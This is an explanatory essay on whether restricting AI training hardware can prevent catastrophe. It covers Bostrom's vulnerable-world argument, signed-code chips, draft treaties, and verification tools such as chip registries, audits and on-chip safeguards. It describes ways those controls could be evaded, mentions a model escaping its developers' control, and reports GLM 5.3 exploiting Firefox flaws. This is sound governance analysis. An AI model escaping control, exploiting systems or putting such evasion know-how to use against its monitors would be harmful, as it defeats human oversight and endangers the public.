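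Byrnes's estimate was also mainly about running an AI, and language models take far less hardware to run than to train. If a human-level AI could run on a gaming graphics card but took a huge cluster to train, controls on training hardware would still work until someone managed to train one or the finished model leaked.

The time a person spends learning gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for training. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. At Byrnes's upper figure of 10^14 FLOP per second, the total is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about four months. At the critic's figure of 10^17, the total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take the same chips more than 300 years. Estimates of how efficiently a chip can imitate a brain therefore differ so much that, depending on which is right, a small business could train such a system or only a large data center could.

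Neither figure includes what it would take to find the algorithm. Evolution gave the human brain much of its structure before birth, and researchers would have to discover something equally useful, perhaps through many failed training runs. But they could train a computer much faster than a child learns, and copy what it learned.

Byrnes's series *Foom & Doom* describes how a new kind of AI could lead suddenly to superintelligence. He restates two of its assumptions in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The new kind of AI would not depend on large amounts of human-written data, and an efficient version would need very little compute to go from knowing nothing to human-level ability. Researchers could therefore repeat and improve their experiments quickly. Byrnes also argues that when people in machine learning try to do a particular thing, they soon get close to the best possible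 efficiency. As evidence, he estimates that apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, changes to the core learning method have improved language models' efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, though he does not consider this analogy strong evidence.

People who expect scale to remain necessary can point out that the best language models have consistently come from developers with huge amounts of compute, as Mertens and colleagues found. The Transformer, the most important change in design, did not reverse this pattern, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. A future design could likewise help a small cluster somewhat and a large one much more. The amount of hardware needed to match the frontier would then stay high even as the amount needed to reach today's level fell.

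This record is good evidence about improvements to language models but weaker evidence about a replacement for them, because the brain shows that a learning system can reach human ability with far less data than any language model uses. Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress came largely from rare changes in design, which trends do not reveal beforehand. A government could closely track the decline in the compute needed to train language models and still have no warning of a new algorithm that needs only a few servers.

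## The argument that cheap hardware makes restrictions futile

If ordinary machines may one day be enough to train a dangerous model, controlling hardware can seem pointless, because no government could keep such machines from everyone who wanted one. The same argument applies to other technologies, and its best-known version is about an imaginary bomb that anyone could make at home.

### Easy nukes

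The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Scientists later worked out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that Szilard had found an easier way, and that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

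In this story, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. He can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, the expelled students start guessing at the reason, and scientists abroad make the same discovery on their own. The government could instead remove the ingredients and keep some only in a few guarded military depots. But civilization can't do without metal, broken glass would lie around for years after a ban, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came for them.

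Bostrom considers four ways a civilization might survive such a technology:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that nobody wants to use the technology destructively.
3. Police so effectively that the authorities can stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.
4. Govern globally, so that states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

He expects little from the first two. Ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe, although he favors slowing the most dangerous research. As for motives, he estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to ruin a civilization. If the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely, then halving the number of willing people covers less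 than a third of one of those six steps, or about 5% of the possibilities.

Bostrom illustrates what the third response might involve by describing a society in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behavior. If this system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of global economic output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and he leaves open whether any technology this dangerous exists.

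Bostrom's paper presents limits on materials as a more specific measure. He calls them a great way to reduce some threats, but useless if the materials are already everywhere when someone discovers the dangerous idea. Skeptics of hardware controls believe AI chips are becoming as widespread as the glass and batteries.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. Some hardware, H, is enough to train a dangerous model.
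2. H is cheap and ubiquitous.
3. Nobody can enforce restrictions on cheap, ubiquitous goods at a tolerable cost.
4. One evader is enough for catastrophe.

Therefore, restricting hardware does not prevent catastrophe.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject at least one premise. If H is cheap and widespread, and nobody can enforce restrictions on such goods, then someone will get H despite the rules. That person will have the hardware to train a dangerous model, and one such person is enough to make the restrictions futile.

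The argument works only if premise 3 requires restrictions to stop every determined person. Speed limits don't have to meet that standard, since police enforce them well enough to save lives even though drivers break them every day. The conclusion also depends on the words "at a tolerable cost", because a government willing to make any sacrifice might still succeed.

H must also be the same hardware throughout the argument. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP, no hardware satisfies both of the first two premises today, because thousands of H100s are too expensive for nearly everyone and a gaming card is far too slow. People who make this argument usually mean that some hardware will soon satisfy both.

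Even a sound version of this argument would show only that restrictions don't prevent a catastrophe. To call them futile, you also have to assume that delaying the catastrophe or making it less likely has no value.

### Keeping hardware from becoming good enough

In a short 2026 forum post, Adam Scholl wrote that it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, on a laptop. He still favored banning AI data centers or powerful chips, because training is so inefficient for now that a ban might seriously slow progress. But he expected someone to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopted controls far more costly or invasive than those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

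One critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that training a dangerous AI on a laptop was more than a hundred years away and that governments could prevent it. The critic argued that if ordinary machines came close to being dangerous, governments could stop chips and algorithms from improving. That would keep premise 2 of the argument above from ever becoming true.

How well this works depends heavily on which kind of progress stops. The table shows how many years it would take until a machine priced like an RTX 5090 gaming card could match the result of a 10^26 FLOP training run with a year or less of computing. It assumes gaming cards' performance per dollar improves as fast as that of AI chips has since 2023, and it ignores the card's limited memory.

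| | Algorithms improve tenfold a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms stop improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve 49% a year | 3.9 years | 7.0 years | 26 years |
| Chips stop improving | 4.6 years | 9.6 years | Never |

Stopping only algorithmic progress gains about two decades, compared with eight months to two and a half years for stopping only chip progress. But chip progress is much easier to stop because it depends on a few companies with enormous factories.

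Superintelligence may take far more than 10^26 FLOP, which would make all these times longer. One participant guessed that a future training cluster would be 100 million times as fast as a future laptop. At the recent rate, better chips alone would close that gap in 46 years, so even Habryka's hundred years requires chip progress to slow down too. Another participant thought it more realistic that machines too small to count as a data center could train models better than today's best in 10 to 15 years.

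### Suppressing small-scale research

To stop algorithmic progress, governments would have to restrict the research itself, because many experiments need little hardware. About half of the 36 discoveries in Barnett's catalog would have been possible on eight H100s. The participant who predicted 10 to 15 years also objected that governments would have to suppress the research or its publication. Habryka agreed that they would have to suppress some research and compared this to existing limits on nuclear research, claiming that the IAEA had heavily curtailed work on cheaper nuclear weapons.

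Another participant doubted the comparison. Physicists have studied laser enrichment of uranium since the 1970s, and a cheap method could make bombs much easier to build. Bostrom gives this as an example of research the world would be better off without. Yet, as far as the participant knew, scientists everywhere are free to develop the underlying lasers and publish their results, and the authorities take an interest only when someone starts building an enrichment system. Habryka accepted this account and proposed a similar rule for AI. Computer scientists could work freely on related subjects, but the authorities would step in if someone tried to publish a way to train models twice as efficiently.

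That rule would be hard to apply, because a researcher may not know that a new method improves training until testing it, and by then colleagues may know about it too. It would also affect many more people than nuclear secrecy does. Nick Tarleton, another participant, expected that if governments banned AI research at institutions, far more people would pursue it independently than now try to improve nuclear weapons. Stopping them would require more restrictions on speech.

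Habryka was about 85% confident that independent researchers would not get far without industrial investment. He also thought that a world willing to adopt strict controls would stigmatize AI research, as ours does nuclear weapons, and that the stigma would keep money and talent away. Tarleton agreed that stigma would reduce the need for force, but put more weight on the possibility that someone would find a much more efficient kind of AI through theory alone. Habryka conceded that a sudden breakthrough in efficiency was the main uncertainty, and that it might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties to guard against one.

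The history of encryption controls gives some reason to doubt that a democracy would keep up such restrictions. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, recall that the US government treated encryption software as a controlled export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed the source code of the RSA algorithm on T-shirts. Courts and officials eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case is a reason for caution about trying to control information, but it is weaker evidence on whether restrictions can slow work that depends on heavy investment.

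### Machines that run only approved programs

Habryka answered premise 3 by arguing that governments could control how people use a common device without taking it away. Game consoles and iPhones already run only signed code. The manufacturer uses a secret key to attach a digital signature to each program it approves. The device uses a matching public key, stored inside it, to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the program since. If the check fails, the program doesn't start. Android phones also require signatures, but have traditionally accepted them from any developer.

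Habryka suggested that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only signed code. An authority could sign programs for film effects or weather forecasting and refuse to sign those for large training runs. He thought this would barely change anyone's life, since hundreds of millions of people use consoles and phones with this restriction and don't mind it.

Tarleton called this "drastically more invasive" than nuclear inspection. The IAEA deals with people who run reactors or handle uranium, while a rule for common hardware would limit what a huge number of people could do with their own machines. No law forces console makers to require signatures, and a console owner who wants to run other programs can buy an ordinary computer. Tarleton later conceded that if unrestricted general-purpose processors stayed on sale and only a few chipmakers had to comply, the important freedoms would survive,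 and one could reasonably say the rule was no more invasive than nuclear inspection.

But that compromise works only while general-purpose processors are too slow for dangerous training. Restricting specialized AI chips while leaving gaming cards alone has much the same limitation. A regulator can tell the two apart today, but the futility argument concerns a future in which gaming cards are good enough for dangerous training.

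A price limit would also weaken with time. At the recent rate of improvement, a chip as fast as the $26,000 H100 would cost less than $1,000 in a little over eight years, and the rule would no longer cover it. Officials faced the same problem when personal computers overtook the supercomputer limits of the 1990s. Some buyers could get around the limit sooner by combining cheap cards. The RTX 4060 sold for $299 at launch and offers about as much speed per dollar as the RTX 5090, though it has too little memory for large models.

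A chip can't easily distinguish training an AI model from drawing a video game, because both consist mostly of multiplying blocks of numbers. In 2021, Nvidia designed its RTX 3060 gaming card to detect a calculation that earned the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at half speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A chip that ran only signed programs wouldn't need to detect the calculation, but it would be hard to decide which programs to sign. Programmers write new code every day, and a signed tool that runs whatever code they give it would also run a training program. An authority would have to keep such tools off the restricted chips or license the people who use them.

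People also break these systems. In 2010, hackers discovered that Sony had made a mistake in signing PlayStation 3 programs, which let them calculate the secret key and sign their own. Under premise 4, a similar failure in AI hardware could lead to a catastrophe rather than lost sales, although an evader would still need enough machines and a working training method.

The largest gap is probably the hardware that people already own. Manufacturers can build signature checks into new chips, but most old chips will still run any program. The checks would have to be introduced years before ordinary machines became dangerous, so that older machines had time to wear out or become obsolete. Habryka's proposal allows for this. He expected governments to have decades, and wanted them to use that time to develop hardware that could block dangerous programs without spying on its owner. If they have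 closer to the 3.9 years in the table, it is already late to start.

### What counts as a tolerable cost

Premise 3 also depends on how much inspection people would tolerate. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AI to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Controls in that world become both more invasive and less effective. Inspectors at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

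Kapoor and Narayanan suggest three signs that a government is taking extraordinary measures: it acts before any harm has occurred, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these apply, the stronger the justification has to be. A signed-code law passed by a legislature would still show the first two signs. They also argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is clearly true of models with public weights, but less so of frontier training, which still depends on chips from a handful of manufacturers.

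Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. The more certain it is that a single evader would cause a catastrophe, the more restriction people would accept to stop one. Bostrom expects that even people very suspicious of surveillance would want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who considers signed code intolerable therefore has to explain why preventing the catastrophe in premise 4 would not justify it. One good answer is that the restrictions might fail or the government might abuse them, in which case people would have given up their freedom without becoming safer.

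### How much harm one evader can do

Premise 4 is true of some dangers and false of others. Bostrom imagines a team of five moderately skilled people working for a year. If they can produce one small nuclear bomb, the world becomes more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If they can produce a disease that kills billions once released, civilization would probably last only a few years. A model that helps criminals break into browsers is more like the bomb, because each attack does limited damage and the total depends on how many people attack.

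When a catastrophe is possible but not certain, the number of evaders matters a great deal. If n people evade the restriction and each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance that any one evader causes a catastrophe | 10 evaders | 100 evaders | 1,000 evaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

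If each evader had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a restriction that reduced the number of evaders from 1,000 to 10 would lower the overall risk from near certainty to about 10%. This would not prevent catastrophe in the argument's sense, but few people would call it futile. If each evader had a 10% chance, the same restriction would still leave a risk of about 65%.

Many people may evade the restrictions, because evaders need not want to hurt anyone. In the discussion under Scholl's post, someone compared building AI to making a pandemic in a garage, which may be possible but hardly anyone attempts. Scholl answered that starting a pandemic takes an unusually deluded or evil person, whereas people can easily convince themselves that superintelligence would be wonderful and the risk small. He therefore doubted that social pressure alone would be enough. This is a serious problem for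 Bostrom's second response, because changing motives would require persuading well-meaning people as well as the few who want destruction.

### Using a delay to prepare

A restriction that eventually fails may still gain time. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that cheaper training lets more developers afford a model of a given ability, and also lets every developer train a better model on the same budget. Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach a new capability first, and others get it later.

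Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer", when only a few companies have a dangerous capability and everyone else can prepare for criminals and terrorists to have it too. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security against hacking, and software makers could use the best models to build defenses before attackers get equally good models. To guard against biological attacks, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as examples of the effort she has in mind.

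Toner's essay replies to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes keeping AI that could help cause mass harm away from malicious people. As Toner describes it, the plan would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into the models. She accepts that terrorists could misuse such models, but thinks that trying to keep a fixed level of AI capability out of their hands forever would fail and damage freedom. In her view, export controls on chips can't stop anyone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement", though they could limit how many groups can build frontier models. She supports holding back new capabilities for a year or two, and suspects that many people who argue for nonproliferation mean little more than that.

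*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and recommends adaptation alongside such controls. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that relying on restriction alone is dangerous because one breakthrough that made training cheap could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

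Kapoor and Narayanan offer cybersecurity as evidence that societies can adapt. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed people at that task for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same programs as attackers, had better access to the software being tested, and used the programs routinely. This precedent is encouraging, but defenders must also fix the flaws they find and get the patches to users. The Firefox flaws that GLM 5.3 exploited already had patches, but users had not yet received them. Hospitals, schools and small government offices are often slower to update than browser users. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of the work that adaptation requires.

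Biology may offer more opportunities for defense. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker who gets good advice from a model still has to obtain materials, use specialized equipment and master techniques that are hard to learn from instructions. Authorities can try to intervene at each step without controlling any AI.

The length of the interval also depends on whether developers publish their models' weights. A small group that must train its own model may need years to catch up with a leading developer, but it can download an equivalent model as soon as someone publishes the weights. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Chip controls can lengthen that gap only if they slow the developers who publish their models, or if developers also stop publishing. Toner acknowledges that the interval could be too short, especially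 if several new threats arrived within a few years.

A strict ban on large training runs could also hinder this kind of preparation. Leading developers can warn of a danger in advance only if they are allowed to build the models that reveal it. If a treaty stopped them while algorithms kept improving, the first group to reach a new capability might be one hiding from inspectors, and nobody else would know what to prepare for.

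### If nobody can control the first dangerous model

Adaptation assumes that whoever builds the first dangerous model can keep it under control. If the model escapes control and acts against people, the catastrophe begins before anyone else has a copy, leaving no time to prepare, even if the company that built it is large and careful. Toner says her argument does not cover this case, because people have long experience with the misuse of new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

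This makes restrictions more important to people who fear loss of control, and also more practical at first. A model too capable for its developers to control would probably be more capable than any that exists today. Unless someone discovers a very different algorithm, training the first such model would take a huge cluster. Clusters that size are neither cheap nor widespread, so premise 2 would be false of the hardware that mattered most.

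Cheap hardware could make restrictions futile later. A ban on large clusters would have to last until researchers had learned to build such a model safely or governments had another way to prevent it. Scholl supported bans to allow time for research on controlling superintelligence, a problem he thought people would probably have to solve eventually. How much time a ban would give them depends on how quickly algorithms improve.

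## Treaty controls on training

A country that stops large training runs on its own gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every state to accept the same limit and check that the others comply. Their fifteen-article draft agreement would stay in force until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

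### How the agreed limit would work

The draft sorts training runs by size.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Its government first sends the agreement's technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the data center and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must approve the run in writing. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

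The hardware rules are meant to keep anyone from skipping this procedure. Each government would register every group of chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared, monitored facility. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, with updates at least every 90 days. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Gaming cards can count too, and at the 16-bit speeds given earlier, about 76 RTX 5090s in one building would reach the limit.

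Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but a sale of chipmaking machines would need both American and Chinese consent, because a country could join the treaty, build up a chip industry and then leave.

At registered sites, owners could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could tell that the chips were not doing forbidden training. Otherwise the chips would have to be switched off. If a member suspected a hidden site in another country, it could request a challenge inspection, and that country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

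Members would not supply AI chips to states outside the agreement. If an outside state tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on its data centers. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

The United States and China would initially run the agreement together, each with a veto. Challenge inspections would need the consent of both, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a majority of a 15-member council decide. The newer version is closer to the real distribution of power, but if one country refused an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

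### Why the limits are where they are

Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10^24 FLOP because that was slightly below the size of the training runs that produced near-frontier models in August 2025, which leaves some margin for better methods. Arms control offers precedents for setting a limit below what countries already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

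Reaching the lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, takes 16 H100s about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Monitoring runs between the two thresholds would show inspectors how much developers can now achieve with a given amount of compute.

The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any individual would spend, and would take a long time to complete a forbidden run. The limit is twice what the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats as clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say it might have to be lowered to eight. The numbers in the earlier draft were best guesses, according to its notes.

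The draft gives governments 120 days to register all their clusters. An appendix sets out a slower schedule that starts with the largest.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Register by | Value of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | None |

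Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time the cluster could first complete a forbidden run. Inspectors therefore have the most time to find the clusters that satellites can't see.

All of this assumes that governments can find existing hardware. Scher and colleagues think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, and that governments would find most small clusters through sales records, interviews and police work. The assumption is weakest for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that China has 100,000 to a million smuggled H100s. Epoch AI counts public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and is nearly certain that the true total is higher.

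They also depend on training methods not improving. If training efficiency tripled every year, the cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years to give the same protection. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, the limit would have to fall that far in 14 months. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

### Plans that let frontier training continue

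Other plans would supervise or slow frontier training without banning it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would make access to chips the reward for accepting supervision. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to states that reject International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that met an international agency's standards for frontier training. Those standards might include risk assessments, security against theft and independent tests of the finished model.

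The plan would begin with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft. Audits and safeguards inside the chips would follow. Fewer countries would need to sign on than under Scher and colleagues' agreement, because the main suppliers are in the United States and four of its allies. Under the plan, the agency would start without China.

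Belfield's plan relies on buyers needing a steady supply of new chips to compete at the frontier. This gives suppliers power over anyone trying to keep up, but much less over someone who wants to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability with old chips. Belfield says the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms or distributed training improved significantly.

A newer proposal limits how companies use their chips rather than how many they have. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that AI companies shift some of their compute from making models more capable to serving customers. In their example, a company cuts the share it spends on improving capabilities from 66% to 20% and spends 51% on serving customers.

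To show that it had really done so, the company would:

1. log every job its chips run, with the user, the chip type, the hours and the code or model involved;
2. convert the hours to a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities;
3. publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some randomly chosen projects from the second group;
4. let an outside auditor check the result.

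A company could cheat by leaving rented compute out of the log or by labeling capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. If a company with a million H100s hid 6% of its compute, it could use those 60,000 chips to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take them 15 months. The plan could therefore slow a race among large companies, but it would be a poor way to enforce a fixed training threshold.

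*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, combines a treaty with a slower AI race. The project calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation to governments, and does not present it as a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centers that both can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s when AI matches the most brilliant people, and allow superintelligence in 2040.

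The plan tolerates some hidden hardware. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Epoch AI estimates that China had legally acquired or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If it hid 1.5% of them, those 18,000 would be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in under six months. Both claims can be true, because a secret project might train one dangerous model quickly and still stay far behind the supervised projects.

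The 98.5% figure is also uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially unsure.

### Finding hidden hardware

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) uses "verification" to mean one party's ability to attest to what another has done. To verify a training limit, inspectors have to find undeclared hardware and check what the declared hardware is doing.

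The search for undeclared hardware starts with accounting. Inspectors add up the chips that factories have made, subtract those that owners have registered or destroyed, and look for the rest. They don't have to visit every chip. If they check a random share f of the chips on a registry and a cheat has secretly removed n of them, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Checking one chip in a thousand at random would almost certainly expose the loss of 10,000 chips. The chance of detection falls to 63% if 1,000 are missing and 1.6% if 16 are. Random audits therefore work well as long as a forbidden run needs thousands of chips. They cannot detect chips that smugglers moved before the registry existed.

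Electricity use and heat can reveal large sites. At the power use Sastry and colleagues calculated, 100,000 H100s draw 125 megawatts, which requires transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Sixteen H100s draw 20 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an office building. Ansari adds that a climate simulation's electricity use can look much like that of AI training, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate.

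Informants are another source of evidence. A large data center needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues propose protecting informants from punishment and offering them and their families asylum.

### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can monitor the data that enters and leaves the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device for the connection between a data center and the outside world. The device records the time and a hash of all the traffic, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors can later ask the owner to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic.

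*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar system that checks a random sample of the recorded work. One way to check is to rerun a job on separate equipment, cut off from all networks, and compare the results. Neither country has to trust the other's chips, and the work stays confidential.

Safeguards inside the chips could eventually replace some inspections. A chip can help prove its location by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometers of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

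Other safeguards would monitor or limit a chip's computation. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built those counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them. A licensing circuit could slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed once its license expired.

Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms on how close they are to use and how well they suit different kinds of agreement. The table shows some of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty.

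| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Confirms which chips are at a site | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Reveals large sites | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Tracks chips from factory to destruction | Near-term |
| FLOP counters | Total the computing each chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Lets an inspector replay parts of a run from saved copies of the model | Needs research |
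| Hardware off-switches | Stop a chip that has no valid license | Needs research |
| Joint approval | Starts a large run only with several governments' digital signatures | Speculative |

The tools that would reveal the most about a training run, or let a treaty body stop one, are the furthest from use. This ranking rests on one researcher's reading of published work, and classified projects may be further along. It is plausible, though, because inspectors and electricity meters have long existed and secure FLOP counters haven't. Ansari expects such counters to take six to eight years or more to reach enough chips. By then they may be harder to require because chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which Ansari thinks could happen as early as 2032.

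*Plan A* is more optimistic and estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers will be ready in one or two years. The gap is smaller if governments start with recorders on network cables, which can monitor chips already in use. The recorders would be fairly cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of *Plan A*, puts the cost of the first equipment at single-digit billions of dollars and the increase in a new data center's cost at 0.1% to 1%.

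On-chip safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat them on a few chips, but doing so on thousands, one at a time, would be very expensive. Ansari suggests copying the IAEA, whose seals are useful because they show when someone has broken them. A backdoor that a government secretly built in at the factory would be more serious, since it would affect every chip.

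### What cheap hardware would undermine

The price of chips and the concentration of chipmaking affect different parts of a treaty. If chips became very cheap but still came from three or four factories, governments could keep counting them and building safeguards into them. This would be harder if many countries could make the chips, even if the chips were expensive.

| Treaty feature | What it depends on | If a few cheap machines were enough |
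|---|---|---|
| Registering large clusters | Few ordinary people owning that much hardware | Governments would have to register offices and homes |
| Satellite and power evidence | Large sites | Almost useless |
| Random audits | Forbidden runs needing thousands of chips | Would miss most cheats |
| Tracking new chips | Few factories | Could continue, with many more buyers to follow |
| Safeguards inside chips | Few designers and factories, and time to replace old chips | Could still work on new chips |
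| Denying chips to outsiders | Few suppliers, and buyers who need many chips | A small purchase or theft would defeat it |
| Informants | Projects with many staff | Weak against a team of three |
| Company disclosures | A few large developers | Would still cover those developers |
| Legal penalties | Courts and police | Would still deter people who expect to be caught |

The cluster limit is the clearest example. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, hardware as fast as 16 H100s will cost about $9,000 in ten years. Astral Codex Ten concludes that once a dangerous model needs only the kind of hardware a university owns, the United States and China can no longer make a deal that works without trust, because either could hide a few supercomputers. Plan A is timed partly to finish before then.

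### Objections, and what nuclear treaties suggest

The simplest objection is that the main powers would refuse a treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to halt development, but they expect this to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. China might also agree because it is behind, and a deal that held both countries at the same level would suit it better than losing.

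Smaller states would have the same incentive to join as under the NPT, which is supervised access to the technology. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's AI chips, could be included the way it is in nuclear controls. It has difficulty signing treaties because of its diplomatic status and is not a party to the NPT, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites.

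But the nuclear record is not good enough for what Scher and colleagues want. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same. The world has survived with nine nuclear states, but Scher and colleagues believe a single superintelligence would be fatal. If they are right, an agreement with four such failures would not prevent catastrophe. People who mainly fear terrorism or an arms race can accept a less effective agreement, because in their view each prevented project makes the world safer.

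That demand for near-perfect compliance explains why the draft allows military strikes. But if the United States or China bombed the other's data centers, it would probably risk nuclear war. Plan A proposes a less dangerous version. Each country would either build its new data centers near the other's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, or give its rival a switch that could destroy them. If the deal collapsed, either side could eliminate the other's new hardware without attacking its territory.

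Secret state projects are harder to counter. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea, which suggests that hiding a large program for long is difficult. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so detection helps only if someone can and will act on it. Chips are also harder to detect than plutonium because they aren't radioactive.

Countries may refuse inspections. The Soviet Union resisted them for much of the Cold War, and the first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to let inspectors weigh and sometimes x-ray trucks outside former missile factories, but not enter the buildings. A recorder on a data center's outside connection is a similar compromise, though Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring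 from the perimeter would be enough.

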